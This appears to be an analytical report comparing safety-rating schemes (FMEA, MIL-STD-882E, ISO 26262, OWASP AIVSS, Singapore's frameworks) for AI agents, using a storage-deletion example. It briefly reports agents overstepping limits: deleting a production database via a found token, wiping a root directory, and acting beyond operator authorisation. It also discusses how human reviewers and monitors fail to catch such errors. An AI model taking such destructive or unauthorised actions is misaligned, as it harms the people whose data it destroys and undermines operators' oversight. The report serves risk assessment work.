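| A | 8: permanent loss of one volume | 8: one task in 50 | 2: an expert reads every command | 128 |
| B | 3: a failed job and a restore | 8: one task in 50 | 10: nobody checks the command before it runs | 240 |
| C | 9: permanent loss of five volumes | 8: one task in 50 | 10: nobody checks the command before it runs | 720 |

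The occurrence rating follows an older automotive manual, in which a failure rate of 1 in 50 gets an 8. The other ratings are judgements. The detection rating accounts for an operator who is outmatched by the agent. If a novice replaced the expert in setting A and could rarely tell a good command from a bad one, the detection rating might rise from 2 to 8, which would raise the product of the three ratings from 128 to 512.

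In 2019, the American and German car-industry bodies AIAG and VDA published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings with an action priority of high, medium or low. They did this because the product gives the three ratings equal weight, so very different problems can get similar numbers. For example, a disastrous failure that is rare and easy to catch (10 × 2 × 2) scores 40, and so does a trivial one that is rare and impossible to catch (2 × 2 × 10). The handbook's table bases the priority on severity first, then occurrence, then detection.

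In the storage example, this reverses the order of A and B. Setting A gets a high priority despite having the lowest product, because a good check does not make up for a severe failure with a frequent cause. Setting B gets a medium priority and C a high one. The labels describe how urgently a team should act, not how large the risk is. For a high-priority setting, the team must either improve its controls or record why the existing ones are adequate.

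### MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E is the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). It combines four categories of severity with five levels of probability:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
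| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A death or a loss of at least $10 million is rated catastrophic. Smaller losses are critical if they reach $1 million, marginal if they reach $100,000, and negligible below that. The categories also cover injuries and environmental damage.

On these bands, all three storage losses are negligible, and an unattended agent with access to the whole account gets a rating no worse than medium in the matrix. The Department of Defense allows a program to use its own definitions with formal approval. If the company divided the money bands by 1,000, the $5,000 loss in A would be critical, the $150 loss in B marginal and the $25,000 loss in C catastrophic.

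The standard describes probability mostly in words. A probable accident, for instance, "will occur several times in the life of an item". A program that uses numbers must write down its definitions. Suppose the company measures probability per clean-up task and calls anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 probable and anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 remote. In A, a wrong deletion takes effect in 1 task in 1,250, which is remote. In B and C, one takes effect in 1 task in 50, which is probable. The risk is therefore medium in A, serious in B and high in C.

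A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is for hazards that can no longer occur. Training and warnings cannot reduce a hazard to this level, so even a perfect reviewer could not bring setting A there, but removing the agent's permission to delete volumes could. The standard also ranks precautions, with design changes first and procedures and training last. It advises against relying on procedures and training alone when the severity is critical or worse, and setting A relies on a review procedure.

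For software, the Department of Defense considers probability too hard to estimate, because most software is specific to its application and its failure rate cannot come from historical data. It therefore combines severity with a control category. According to Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, no other safety standard uses this approach. The categories are:

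| Category | What the software does | Who or what can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls something hazardous | Nobody, in any way planned beforehand |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls something hazardous, or displays information that needs an immediate response | Independent safeguards, or an operator with a prepared action, in time to prevent or limit the harm |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions | Several independent safeguards for each hazard |
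| 4. Influential | Informs safety-related decisions | No action is needed to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls anything hazardous nor informs such decisions | Not applicable |

Setting A fits category 2 better than category 3, even though the expert must approve the command, because the expert is the only safeguard. Setting B is also in category 2, because the agent can't delete the snapshots and the operator has thirty days to use them. Setting C is in category 1.

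A second matrix combines severity and control category into a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most checking. The index is 2 in setting A, 3 in B and 1 in C. With an index of 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the system's safety in depth. If they skip any of this, the program manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal acceptance of a high risk. Analysing the code reveals less about a language model than about ordinary software, because developers have no complete blueprint of the model's internal logic, as Touzet and colleagues point out.

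An agent can outmatch its operator in speed or knowledge. Category 2 requires both time to intervene and an intervention planned beforehand. A novice who had an hour to intervene but didn't know what to do would leave the agent in category 1. In setting A, that would raise the index from 2 to 1. When the severity is negligible, categories 1 to 4 all get an index of 4, so a company that kept the military money bands would get the same index for an attentive expert and an absent novice.

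DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Defense Department working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise or replace it.

### ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its unit of analysis is a fault in a particular driving situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a dark, winding country road. Engineers then assign three classes:

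- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs up to E4, for situations that take up more than a tenth of operating time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. In C1, at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, in C2 at least 90%, and in C3 fewer than 90%.

A table converts the classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. If no class is zero, the level depends on the sum of the three class numbers: 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower sums get "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

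Strictly, none of the storage settings gets an ASIL, because deleting a volume injures nobody. The example needs a substitute severity scale, with S1 for a recoverable setback, S2 for the permanent loss of one volume and S3 for the loss of several.

| Setting | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S2 | E4: the volume is unattached for most of the week | C2: the expert stops 96% of wrong deletions | ASIL B |
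| B | S1 | E4: as in A | C3: nobody can prevent the failed job | ASIL B |
| C | S3 | E4: as in A | C3: the operator cannot prevent the loss | ASIL D |

Exposure measures how often the situation occurs, not how often the agent errs. An agent that misreads one task in 50 therefore gets the same ASIL as one that misreads one in 5,000. The ASIL sets how hard developers must work to make the fault rare.

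The operator's speed and knowledge both affect the rating through controllability. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) describes controllability as a class that needs extensive testing with people. The 96% assumed for the expert is generous, since testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer with that refusal rate belongs in C3, which would raise setting A to ASIL C.

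A misreading may also fall outside the standard. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes a system's nominal performance, and an agent that flawlessly carries out the wrong task has arguably not malfunctioned. Van Eikema Hommes notes that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than from code that departs from them. A separate car standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

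### How the ratings compare

| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per task | $4 | $3 | $500 |
| FMEA product | 128 | 240 | 720 |
| FMEA action priority | High | Medium | High |
| MIL-STD-882E risk | Medium | Serious | High |
| MIL-STD-882E software index (1 is most critical) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL B | ASIL B | ASIL D |

Every method ranks setting C highest, although the action priority ties it with A. The rankings of A and B, whose expected losses are almost equal, differ between methods. Whether an organisation should worry more about a rare permanent loss or a frequent small one depends on which losses it can withstand, but each scheme's tables already contain an answer.

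### When slow detection makes the damage worse

In a car factory, an inspector who finds a cracked part prevents all the damage it would have done on the road, so a team can rate severity and detection separately. An agent's actions often aren't inspected before they cause harm, and the damage grows until someone stops it, so slow detection also raises severity.

The slow agent from the loss model damages two customer records a second, at a cost of $0.50 each after recovery. In nine cases out of ten, an alarm works and the operator halts the agent after a minute, for a loss of $60. If the alarm fails, the agent runs for an hour and the loss is $3,600. The average loss per misreading is 0.9 × $60 + 0.1 × $3,600, or $414.

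A team can easily count the alarm twice, by rating severity at $60 because the alarm limits the damage, and then cutting the likelihood by 90% because the alarm catches most errors. The result is $6, about a seventieth of the true average. The team has wrongly treated an error that the alarm catches after a minute as if it had done no damage.

The same mistake is easy to make in Setting B. Its severity is already only S1 because of the snapshots. A team that also put B in C1, because the operator can easily restore the volume, would get QM instead of ASIL B. In FMEA, changing detection from 10 to 2 for the same reason would lower the product from 240 to 48.

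A team can also leave out the stopping time by rating the severity of one wrong record and assuming that the detection rating covers the rest. The detection rating describes whether anyone notices the error, not how many records the agent has damaged by then. The fast agent from the loss model would therefore get the same score as the slow one, although it would do its full $5,000 of damage before anyone could halt it in response to the same alarm.

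To avoid both errors, a team can draw a line at the first effect. Checks that catch the misreading before that moment lower the likelihood. Everything that happens afterwards, including the stopping time and any recovery, belongs in severity. If a safeguard sometimes fails, each outcome needs a row of its own:

| Outcome | Chance per misreading | Loss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
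| Alarm works, agent runs for a minute | 90% | $60 | $54 |
| Alarm fails, agent runs for an hour | 10% | $3,600 | $360 |

The second row accounts for 87% of the average loss, and a single rating for the typical case would miss it.

The storage ratings above follow this rule. In B and C, detection is 10 because nothing checks the command before it runs, and the snapshots count only towards severity.

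Another option is to fix severity at the loss with no intervention and let controllability cover everything people do. This suits harms that are either avoided or not, such as a car crash or a single payment or deletion. It works less well for gradual damage. In the alarm example, it gives 0.1 × $3,600, or $360, which leaves out the $54 of damage done while the operator is responding. The fast agent finishes in 25 seconds, so the alarm would have to count as no control.

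Whichever method a team chooses, it should record which safeguards each rating assumes. MIL-STD-882E helps by separating the initial risk, a fixed baseline, from the target risk the program expects to reach with its precautions.

### Do the scores mean anything?

A common objection to FMEA is that it multiplies ranks, which show order but not proportion: an 8 need not be twice as bad as a 4. On the automotive scale used above, cutting the failure rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 reduces the risk by 90%, but it lowers the occurrence rating only from 8 to 6, which reduces the product of the ranks by a quarter.

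If each step in rank means ten times the risk, the ranks should be added. Defenders of the FMEA product therefore can't justify multiplying ranks by replying that they often stand for equal ratios, as on the Richter scale. ISO 26262 in effect adds its ranks, and the boundaries of its higher exposure and controllability classes are about a factor of ten apart. Its table is therefore easier to defend than the FMEA product if its severity classes are spaced similarly, which is hard to establish for injuries.

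The best-known case against risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which shows that a matrix can give the higher label to the smaller risk. This happens in the storage example, where setting B is rated serious and setting A medium, although A has the higher expected loss. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

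"What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (Cox, 2008) found that risk matrices can do worse than random guesses when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Organisations that supervise agents sensibly may create this pattern themselves. They assign reviewers to the dangerous tasks, which makes severe errors rarer, and let agents make small, recoverable mistakes unsupervised.

A matrix also does not show how much two risks differ. The expected loss in C is more than 160 times that in B, but their labels are adjacent. The top category has no upper limit, so losses of $10 million and $10 billion are both rated catastrophic.

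One defense of the matrix is that it is meant for cases without good numbers. The Department of Defense prefers representative frequency data when they exist and accepts verbal levels when they do not. Verbal levels are reasonable for a first sorting of hazards. But a company that can already estimate losses of $4, $3 and $500 gains nothing by converting them into labels, and without such estimates it would be guessing which row to use. Duijm, in a 2015 review of the criticisms, recommended continuous scales in some cases, which would at least show how much the losses differ.

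*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, proposes a matrix that replaces the doubtful input, probability, with the effectiveness of the precautions. This would suit agents, because a company can check whether a snapshot exists more easily than it can estimate how often a model misreads "unused". The matrix may still overrate a precaution that nobody has tested.

Van Eikema Hommes is more concerned about optimistic ratings of exposure and controllability. In one example, a car's cruise control fails to slow down on a tight exit ramp, and the car hits the one in front. The severity is S3, but drivers spend little time on such ramps (E2), and the examples in ISO 26262 treat the loss of a driver-assistance system as easy to control (C0 or C1), so a potentially fatal hazard is rated QM. The evidence for that controllability class is unclear, and research on cockpit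 automation gives reason to doubt it. The final rating could still be higher, because the standard uses the highest rating across all driving situations.

Where valid data are missing, Van Eikema Hommes suggests using severity alone, as the aviation software standard DO-178C does. Some in the car industry object to the cost, while others argue that large production runs spread it. For agents, severity alone is a sensible default when nobody has measured how well operators intervene, because it avoids lowering a rating merely because a stop button exists. But it gives setting A the same rating with or without the expert, so it can't be used to judge whether a reviewer is worth paying for.

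### Applying these methods to AI agents

Brewer and colleagues studied automated systems that keep a car in its lane and found that some hazards can have different ASILs at different levels of automation. They also treated driver inattention as a foreseeable misuse. By the same logic, an agent needs a new rating when it switches from asking for approval to acting alone, and the old rating should already have allowed for a reviewer who approves commands without reading them.

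Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, use a version of FMEA to sort problems in agents that are already running. They take their four severity levels from MIL-STD-882E. A catastrophic finding halts processing, a critical one goes to a person, a marginal one gets periodic sampling, and software handles the negligible ones. They replace FMEA's detection rating with an exposure rating, which covers how many components a failure affects and for how long. The exposure rating captures some of the accumulated damage that the detection rating leaves out.

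The researchers tested the method on an early, faulty system for auditing documents, with 220 runs on synthetic files. The rules sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 marginal ones to automated tracking, which cut the number of findings people had to review by a factor of 43. But the monitors could not distinguish files with planted errors from clean ones, which the researchers attribute to defects in the system that masked the errors. The test therefore shows how much work the rules save, but it provides much less evidence about whether they send the right findings to people.

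Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, extend FMEA to failures in which no single part is broken. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. They look for causes at four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the wider network and its governance. Deleting the shared volume could have causes at the second level, because the agent skipped a check, and at the third, because it went beyond what the operator had authorised.

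They also warn against multiplying the failure rates of agents that share a model. For example, one agent might propose deletions and a second approve them, with each misreading "unused" in one task in 50. Multiplying gives a joint error rate of one task in 2,500, but the actual rate is one in 50 if both agents misread the same tasks. Any rating also expires when the model, its instructions or its tools change, so a company that updates its agents every few weeks would have to repeat at least part of the analysis each time.

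Not every hazard needs a score. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. A company could do the same for its storage account. It would make it technically impossible for an agent to delete the last copy of any volume, however unlikely that error seems, and rate only the mistakes that remain possible. Developers cannot yet give such guarantees for the models themselves, so the firm limits have to come from permissions and backups.

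## Severity scales written for AI agents

FMEA, MIL-STD-882E and ISO 26262 predate AI agents, so a team has to adapt them before using them to rate an agent. Since late 2025, security specialists and government bodies have written schemes specifically for agents. These schemes cover what an agent can access in some detail, but they cover how fast it works and who supervises it in much less.

### A vulnerability score with an uplift for agents

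OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) has the most explicit arithmetic of the schemes here. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026.

AIVSS starts with a flaw's score under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws from 0 to 10. The CVSS score combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw with the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. AIVSS then adds to that score, on the theory that an agent multiplies the harm a flaw can do. In OWASP's example, a flaw that exposes a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool and catastrophic in an agent that can read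 the database and email its contents to a competitor.

Uplift = (10 − base) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

Score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The sum covers ten features of the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if nobody has. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. A final score of 9 or more is critical, 7 to 8.9 is high, 4 to 6.9 is medium, and anything lower is low.

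The uplift adds part of the gap between the base score and 10, so a flaw with a base score of 9.4 can gain at most 0.6 points, while one with a base score of 2.1 can gain up to 7.9. Final scores are therefore closer together than base scores. In OWASP's ten worked examples, base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and final scores from 7.1 to 10.0. The uplift raises the number of examples rated critical from three to seven.

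### Scoring the storage example

None of the ten worked examples involves a deleted volume, but one causes similar damage, with high losses of integrity and availability and no stolen data. In that example, malware feeds false readings to a water-treatment agent, which shuts off a city's supply. The example's base is 6.9, and using it for the shared volume gives the following ratings, which are judgements based on OWASP's rubric.

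| Factor | What earns a full 1 | Setting A | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production without human approval | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account | 0.5 | 1 |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive its actions | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Highly variable behaviour with weak guardrails | 0.5 | 1 |
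| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can switch between roles or customers' accounts | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools, or write and run code | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 3.5 | 5.5 |

With the default threat multiplier, the uplift is 3.1 × 0.35 × 0.97 = 1.05 in setting A and 3.1 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 1.65 in setting C. Before any mitigation, A scores 8.0 and C scores 8.6. Both scores are in the high band, and OWASP advises teams to treat scores within a band as equivalent, but the expected losses in the previous section were $4 per task in A and $500 per task in C.

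The mitigation factor separates them. If the company has tested its expert reviewer and can count the review as a strong safeguard, setting A's score falls to 5.3, which is medium. If the review counts only as a partial safeguard, A scores 6.6. Setting C has no safeguard, so its score stays at 8.6.

Even the strongest safeguard lowers the score by only a third, although the expert in setting A is assumed to stop 96% of wrong deletions. OWASP set this limit because it believes no safeguard can anticipate everything an agent might do. It says the figure is provisional and could change once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

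The ten factors also count equally, regardless of how much each one matters in a given case. Requiring human approval for every command in setting C would reduce autonomy from 1 to 0 and lower the score by 0.3 points. Completing the agent's logs and clearing its memory between tasks would lower the score by the same amount but would not prevent the loss of the volume.

### Honest misreadings on a security scale

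OWASP recognises that an agent can do serious damage without an attacker. In one of its scenarios, an agent with broad privileges reads "clear cache" as an order to delete the root directory, which holds everything on the machine. But none of its ten scored examples involves a misread instruction. Eight involve an attacker or malware, and the other two involve leftover credentials and missing logs.

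Much of a CVSS score depends on how an attacker gains access, which is hard to rate when nobody is attacking. A flaw scores lower if exploiting it requires high privileges, because few attackers have them. An agent that has been given administrator rights by its operator already has those privileges, and they make a misreading more harmful. A rater who applied CVSS literally would still lower the score because of them.

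The formula also omits how often the agent misreads its instructions. A software flaw remains until someone fixes it, so a security team mainly needs to know whether attackers can use it. But an agent may misread one task in 50 or one in 5,000, and AIVSS gives both the same score. The closest factor, non-determinism, can even lower the score of an agent that errs more often. An agent that always interprets "unused" as "unattached" would delete the shared volume every time, yet it would get a lower rating than one that does so occasionally, because its behavior is more predictable.

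CVSS rates damage to a system as none, low or high. The rating doesn't include a count of the records lost or account for whether they can be recovered. CVSS 4.0 has an optional label for how a system recovers after an attack, but the label doesn't change the score. This is why the base score for a city's water supply could also be used for a storage volume.

Substitutions fit even less well. Suppose an agent fills an analyst's charts with test data. The live system is intact and no secrets have leaked, so a strict rater could give the flaw a base of 0. With setting C's factors, the formula would still produce a score of 5.3, entirely from the agent's features. The score would be the same whether the charts were used to illustrate a newsletter or to decide which shops to close.

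When the uplift in an AIVSS score is much larger than the base, OWASP tells teams to restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. This advice still suits misreadings well, because a company can remove an agent's permission to delete volumes even though it can't remove the ambiguity from "unused".

### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, takes a less numerical approach. It treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood and lists factors that affect each. Version 1.5 came out on 20 May, with an update on 5 June.

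| Raises the impact | Raises the likelihood |
|---|---|
| A use with little tolerance for error | More freedom for the agent to plan its own steps |
| Access to sensitive data | A more complex task |
| Access to external systems, which the agent could disrupt or leak data to | Access to external systems, which could expose the agent to attack |
| Permission to change data, or a wide range of possible actions | An outside supplier whose agent the organisation can't fully inspect |
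| Actions that are hard to reverse | A more complex system, such as several agents that make decisions together |

This division suits the storage example better than a single score does. Setting B has a lower impact than the other two and setting A has a lower likelihood, so setting C is the riskiest. The framework has no points or weights, so it can't rank A against B.

Neither column includes speed, although IMDA warns elsewhere that agents can act too fast for anyone to detect and prevent an unauthorised action. Two agents that differ only in speed would therefore get the same ratings, as would the two in the loss model, where one changes 2 records a second and the other 400.

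The framework covers the people who approve an agent's actions in much more detail. IMDA wants organisations to require approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when the agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its normal work. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For the riskiest actions, the organisation can require a written justification before the approver decides. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action.

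IMDA also recommends auditing the approvers. A low rate of rejected or modified actions may indicate rubber-stamping, and very short response times may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the agent. Both measures are ambiguous, since a reviewer should reject few actions from a very good agent, and an expert may recognise a safe command at once. Planting a few wrong commands, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, would test more directly whether reviewers catch errors.

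Approvers must have the expertise to judge the actions, and IMDA gives the example of people who build software with an agent but can't assess the code. In one of its case studies, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, helps such users by explaining complex commands in plain language, including any side effects. An explanation such as "I'm going to delete a volume that is unused" would help less in the storage example, because it would repeat the misreading.

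In another case study, Dayos, a business software company, turned the factors into a working rule when it replaced its IT help desk system with an agent. It first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

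The question about review comes closer to covering stopping time than anything in IMDA's own lists, because a person can't realistically review an action that finishes in a second. The case study reports what Dayos saved on licences but not how often the agent made mistakes. It may also overstate how reversible some actions are. Access requests are in the lowest tier, which Dayos regards as fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample of that tier biweekly. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't reverse the disclosure of anything someone read before then.

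### Two simpler schemes

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency and a local university. A team first lists what its agent can do, such as run code or make payments, and identifies the risks of each capability. It then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. Impact depends on the domain, the use, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is. Likelihood depends mainly on how easily the failure could occur and, for an attack, how much access it requires.

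The team then sets a minimum for each rating and must add controls for every risk that meets both minimums. In one example, a fictional company assesses an agent that lets people without technical skills build web apps. The company rates deleting database tables 3 for impact, because the apps run only in a staging environment, and 4 for likelihood, because Replit's agent had already deleted a database. Its minimum is 3 for both ratings, so it must add controls for this risk. Of the agent's 48 possible risks, 25 remain.

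The impact rating assumes that the agent can't get out of staging, but the PocketOS agent was also working in staging when it found a token that let it delete the production database. The likelihood rating is debatable too. Khoo and colleagues rate likelihood 4 out of 5 but describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce. Another team could easily have chosen 2, and the risk would then have fallen below the minimum of 3 and dropped off the list.

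Requiring a minimum likelihood is dangerous for severe risks. In a second example, which involves an agent that researches topics on the web, the company requires controls only for risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Those limits reduce 38 possible risks to 10, which makes the work manageable, but a catastrophic risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would need no controls.

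*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026), a review, rates failures by the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and whether anyone could detect the failure before it did harm. In one example, which closely resembles the storage misreading, an agent deletes active files because they match the word "old". The review rates this failure as high severity.

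All 12 failures in the table are rated high or critical, so the ratings are little help in setting priorities. Syed and colleagues describe them as illustrative, unvalidated judgements based on typical high-stakes settings. The review also sorts deployments into four tiers by how recoverable a failure would be, which is more useful for the storage example. An irreversible loss belongs in the top tier and a significant but recoverable one in the second, so the same deletion could fall in either tier, depending on whether a snapshot exists.

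### Where each scheme puts the factors

The table shows where the factors defined in the first section appear in the four schemes. "Severity" includes what some of them call impact.

| | OWASP | IMDA | Khoo and colleagues | Syed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action space | Severity | Severity | Neither rating, but it determines which risks the team considers | Nowhere |
| Speed | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere |
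| Reach | Severity, through damage to connected systems | Severity, through external systems and the number of business processes | Severity, in part, through how critical the system is | Severity |
| Irreversibility | Nowhere | Severity | Nowhere | Severity |
| Operator expertise | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| Stopping time | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere |

"Nowhere" means the factor is missing from the listed criteria. A team can still add it, and IMDA describes its own list as incomplete. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, so they may overlook speed, which had a large effect in the loss model.

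The schemes also differ on autonomy. IMDA counts it towards likelihood, while OWASP and Syed and colleagues count it towards severity. Either can be right, depending on the error. Autonomy affects only the likelihood of a single wrong deletion, but it also raises the severity of an error whose damage grows until someone stops the agent.

None of the four schemes rates the operator. In AIVSS, the autonomy factor is 0 when a person approves every action, whether a storage engineer or a novice. An assessor could account for this difference through the mitigation factor, because OWASP reserves the largest reduction for validated safeguards. A reviewer who approves most of the dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would arguably count as a weak safeguard. Setting A would then score 8.0 instead of 5.3.

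The other schemes mention the problem but don't include it in a rating. IMDA requires approvers to have expertise. Syed and colleagues note that supervision is difficult when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside that person's field, but their four criteria include neither condition. Khoo and colleagues describe a web-app agent meant for people without technical skills, but the explanation of its deletion risk doesn't mention what those users might fail to notice.

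In June 2026, OWASP's generative AI project published a maturity model that grades the whole organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026) describes six types of deployment, from unapproved tools to agents built in-house, and four levels of governance. A company can compare the two to see whether its controls are too weak for the agents it runs. A company at the highest level, with live dashboards and a way to pause its agents, could still put a novice in charge of one. ISO 26262's controllability class, written for drivers, comes closer to rating an operator than any of these schemes.

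### Can anyone trust the ratings?

People often disagree when they score the same flaw. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated some parts of the score inconsistently, even for common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. AIVSS requires CVSS 4.0, but the study used an earlier version, so it doesn't show how consistently people use 4.0.

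AIVSS adds ten more judgements to the CVSS score. In setting C, self-modification got 0 because the agent can't change its own configuration. But the rubric gives a full 1 to an agent that can "generate/execute code", and another rater could reasonably decide that issuing commands counts. If the same rater also decided that scanning the whole cloud account counts as broad context, the sum would rise from 5.5 to 7 and the score from 8.6 to 9.0, which would change the agent's rating from high to critical.

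Using a language model as the rater saves time but doesn't establish which rating is correct. In Tang and colleagues' study of coding sessions, the model agreed with the researchers' severity labels less often than the researchers agreed with each other. Anthropic's 1-to-10 risk scores and the Princeton safety metric also rely on a model's judgement. A model may be more consistent than a group of people and still repeat the same error. If it interprets "unused" the same way the agent did, it may rate the deletion of the shared volume as routine maintenance every time.

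An average can also hide a single severe finding, as it can with Anthropic's risk scores. OWASP tells users not to average scores across findings because the scores, like the ranks in FMEA, put findings in order but don't measure how much they differ in severity. Yet OWASP's formula averages ten ratings that have the same limitation.

### The case for rough ratings

An organisation has to decide what an agent may do before it has years of data on the agent's mistakes. Its estimates often need to be only precise enough to choose between options that are far apart. In setting A, the expert's review saves an average of $96 per task. If each review costs $20, it is worth paying for, and would be even if the agent misread instructions only a quarter as often as the company thought.

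Coarse categories also reduce the harm from disagreement. Two raters who can't agree whether a deletion scores 8.6 or 9.0 may still agree that it needs approval. OWASP recommends using the severity band instead of the decimal score and is working on a decision-tree method that produces an action instead of a number. When raters disagree about the band, the company can choose the stricter one if the extra review takes little effort.

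The most useful questions in these schemes have answers that a team can check. The team can look up whether the agent has permission to delete volumes and test whether a deletion is reversible by restoring a copy. Wunder and colleagues found that most users knew about the problems with CVSS but still considered it useful. Answering a question about snapshots may lead someone to discover that there are none, even if the final score is wrong.

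Rough ratings help least when the options are close, as settings A and B are. But choosing wrongly between those two costs only about a dollar per task on average.
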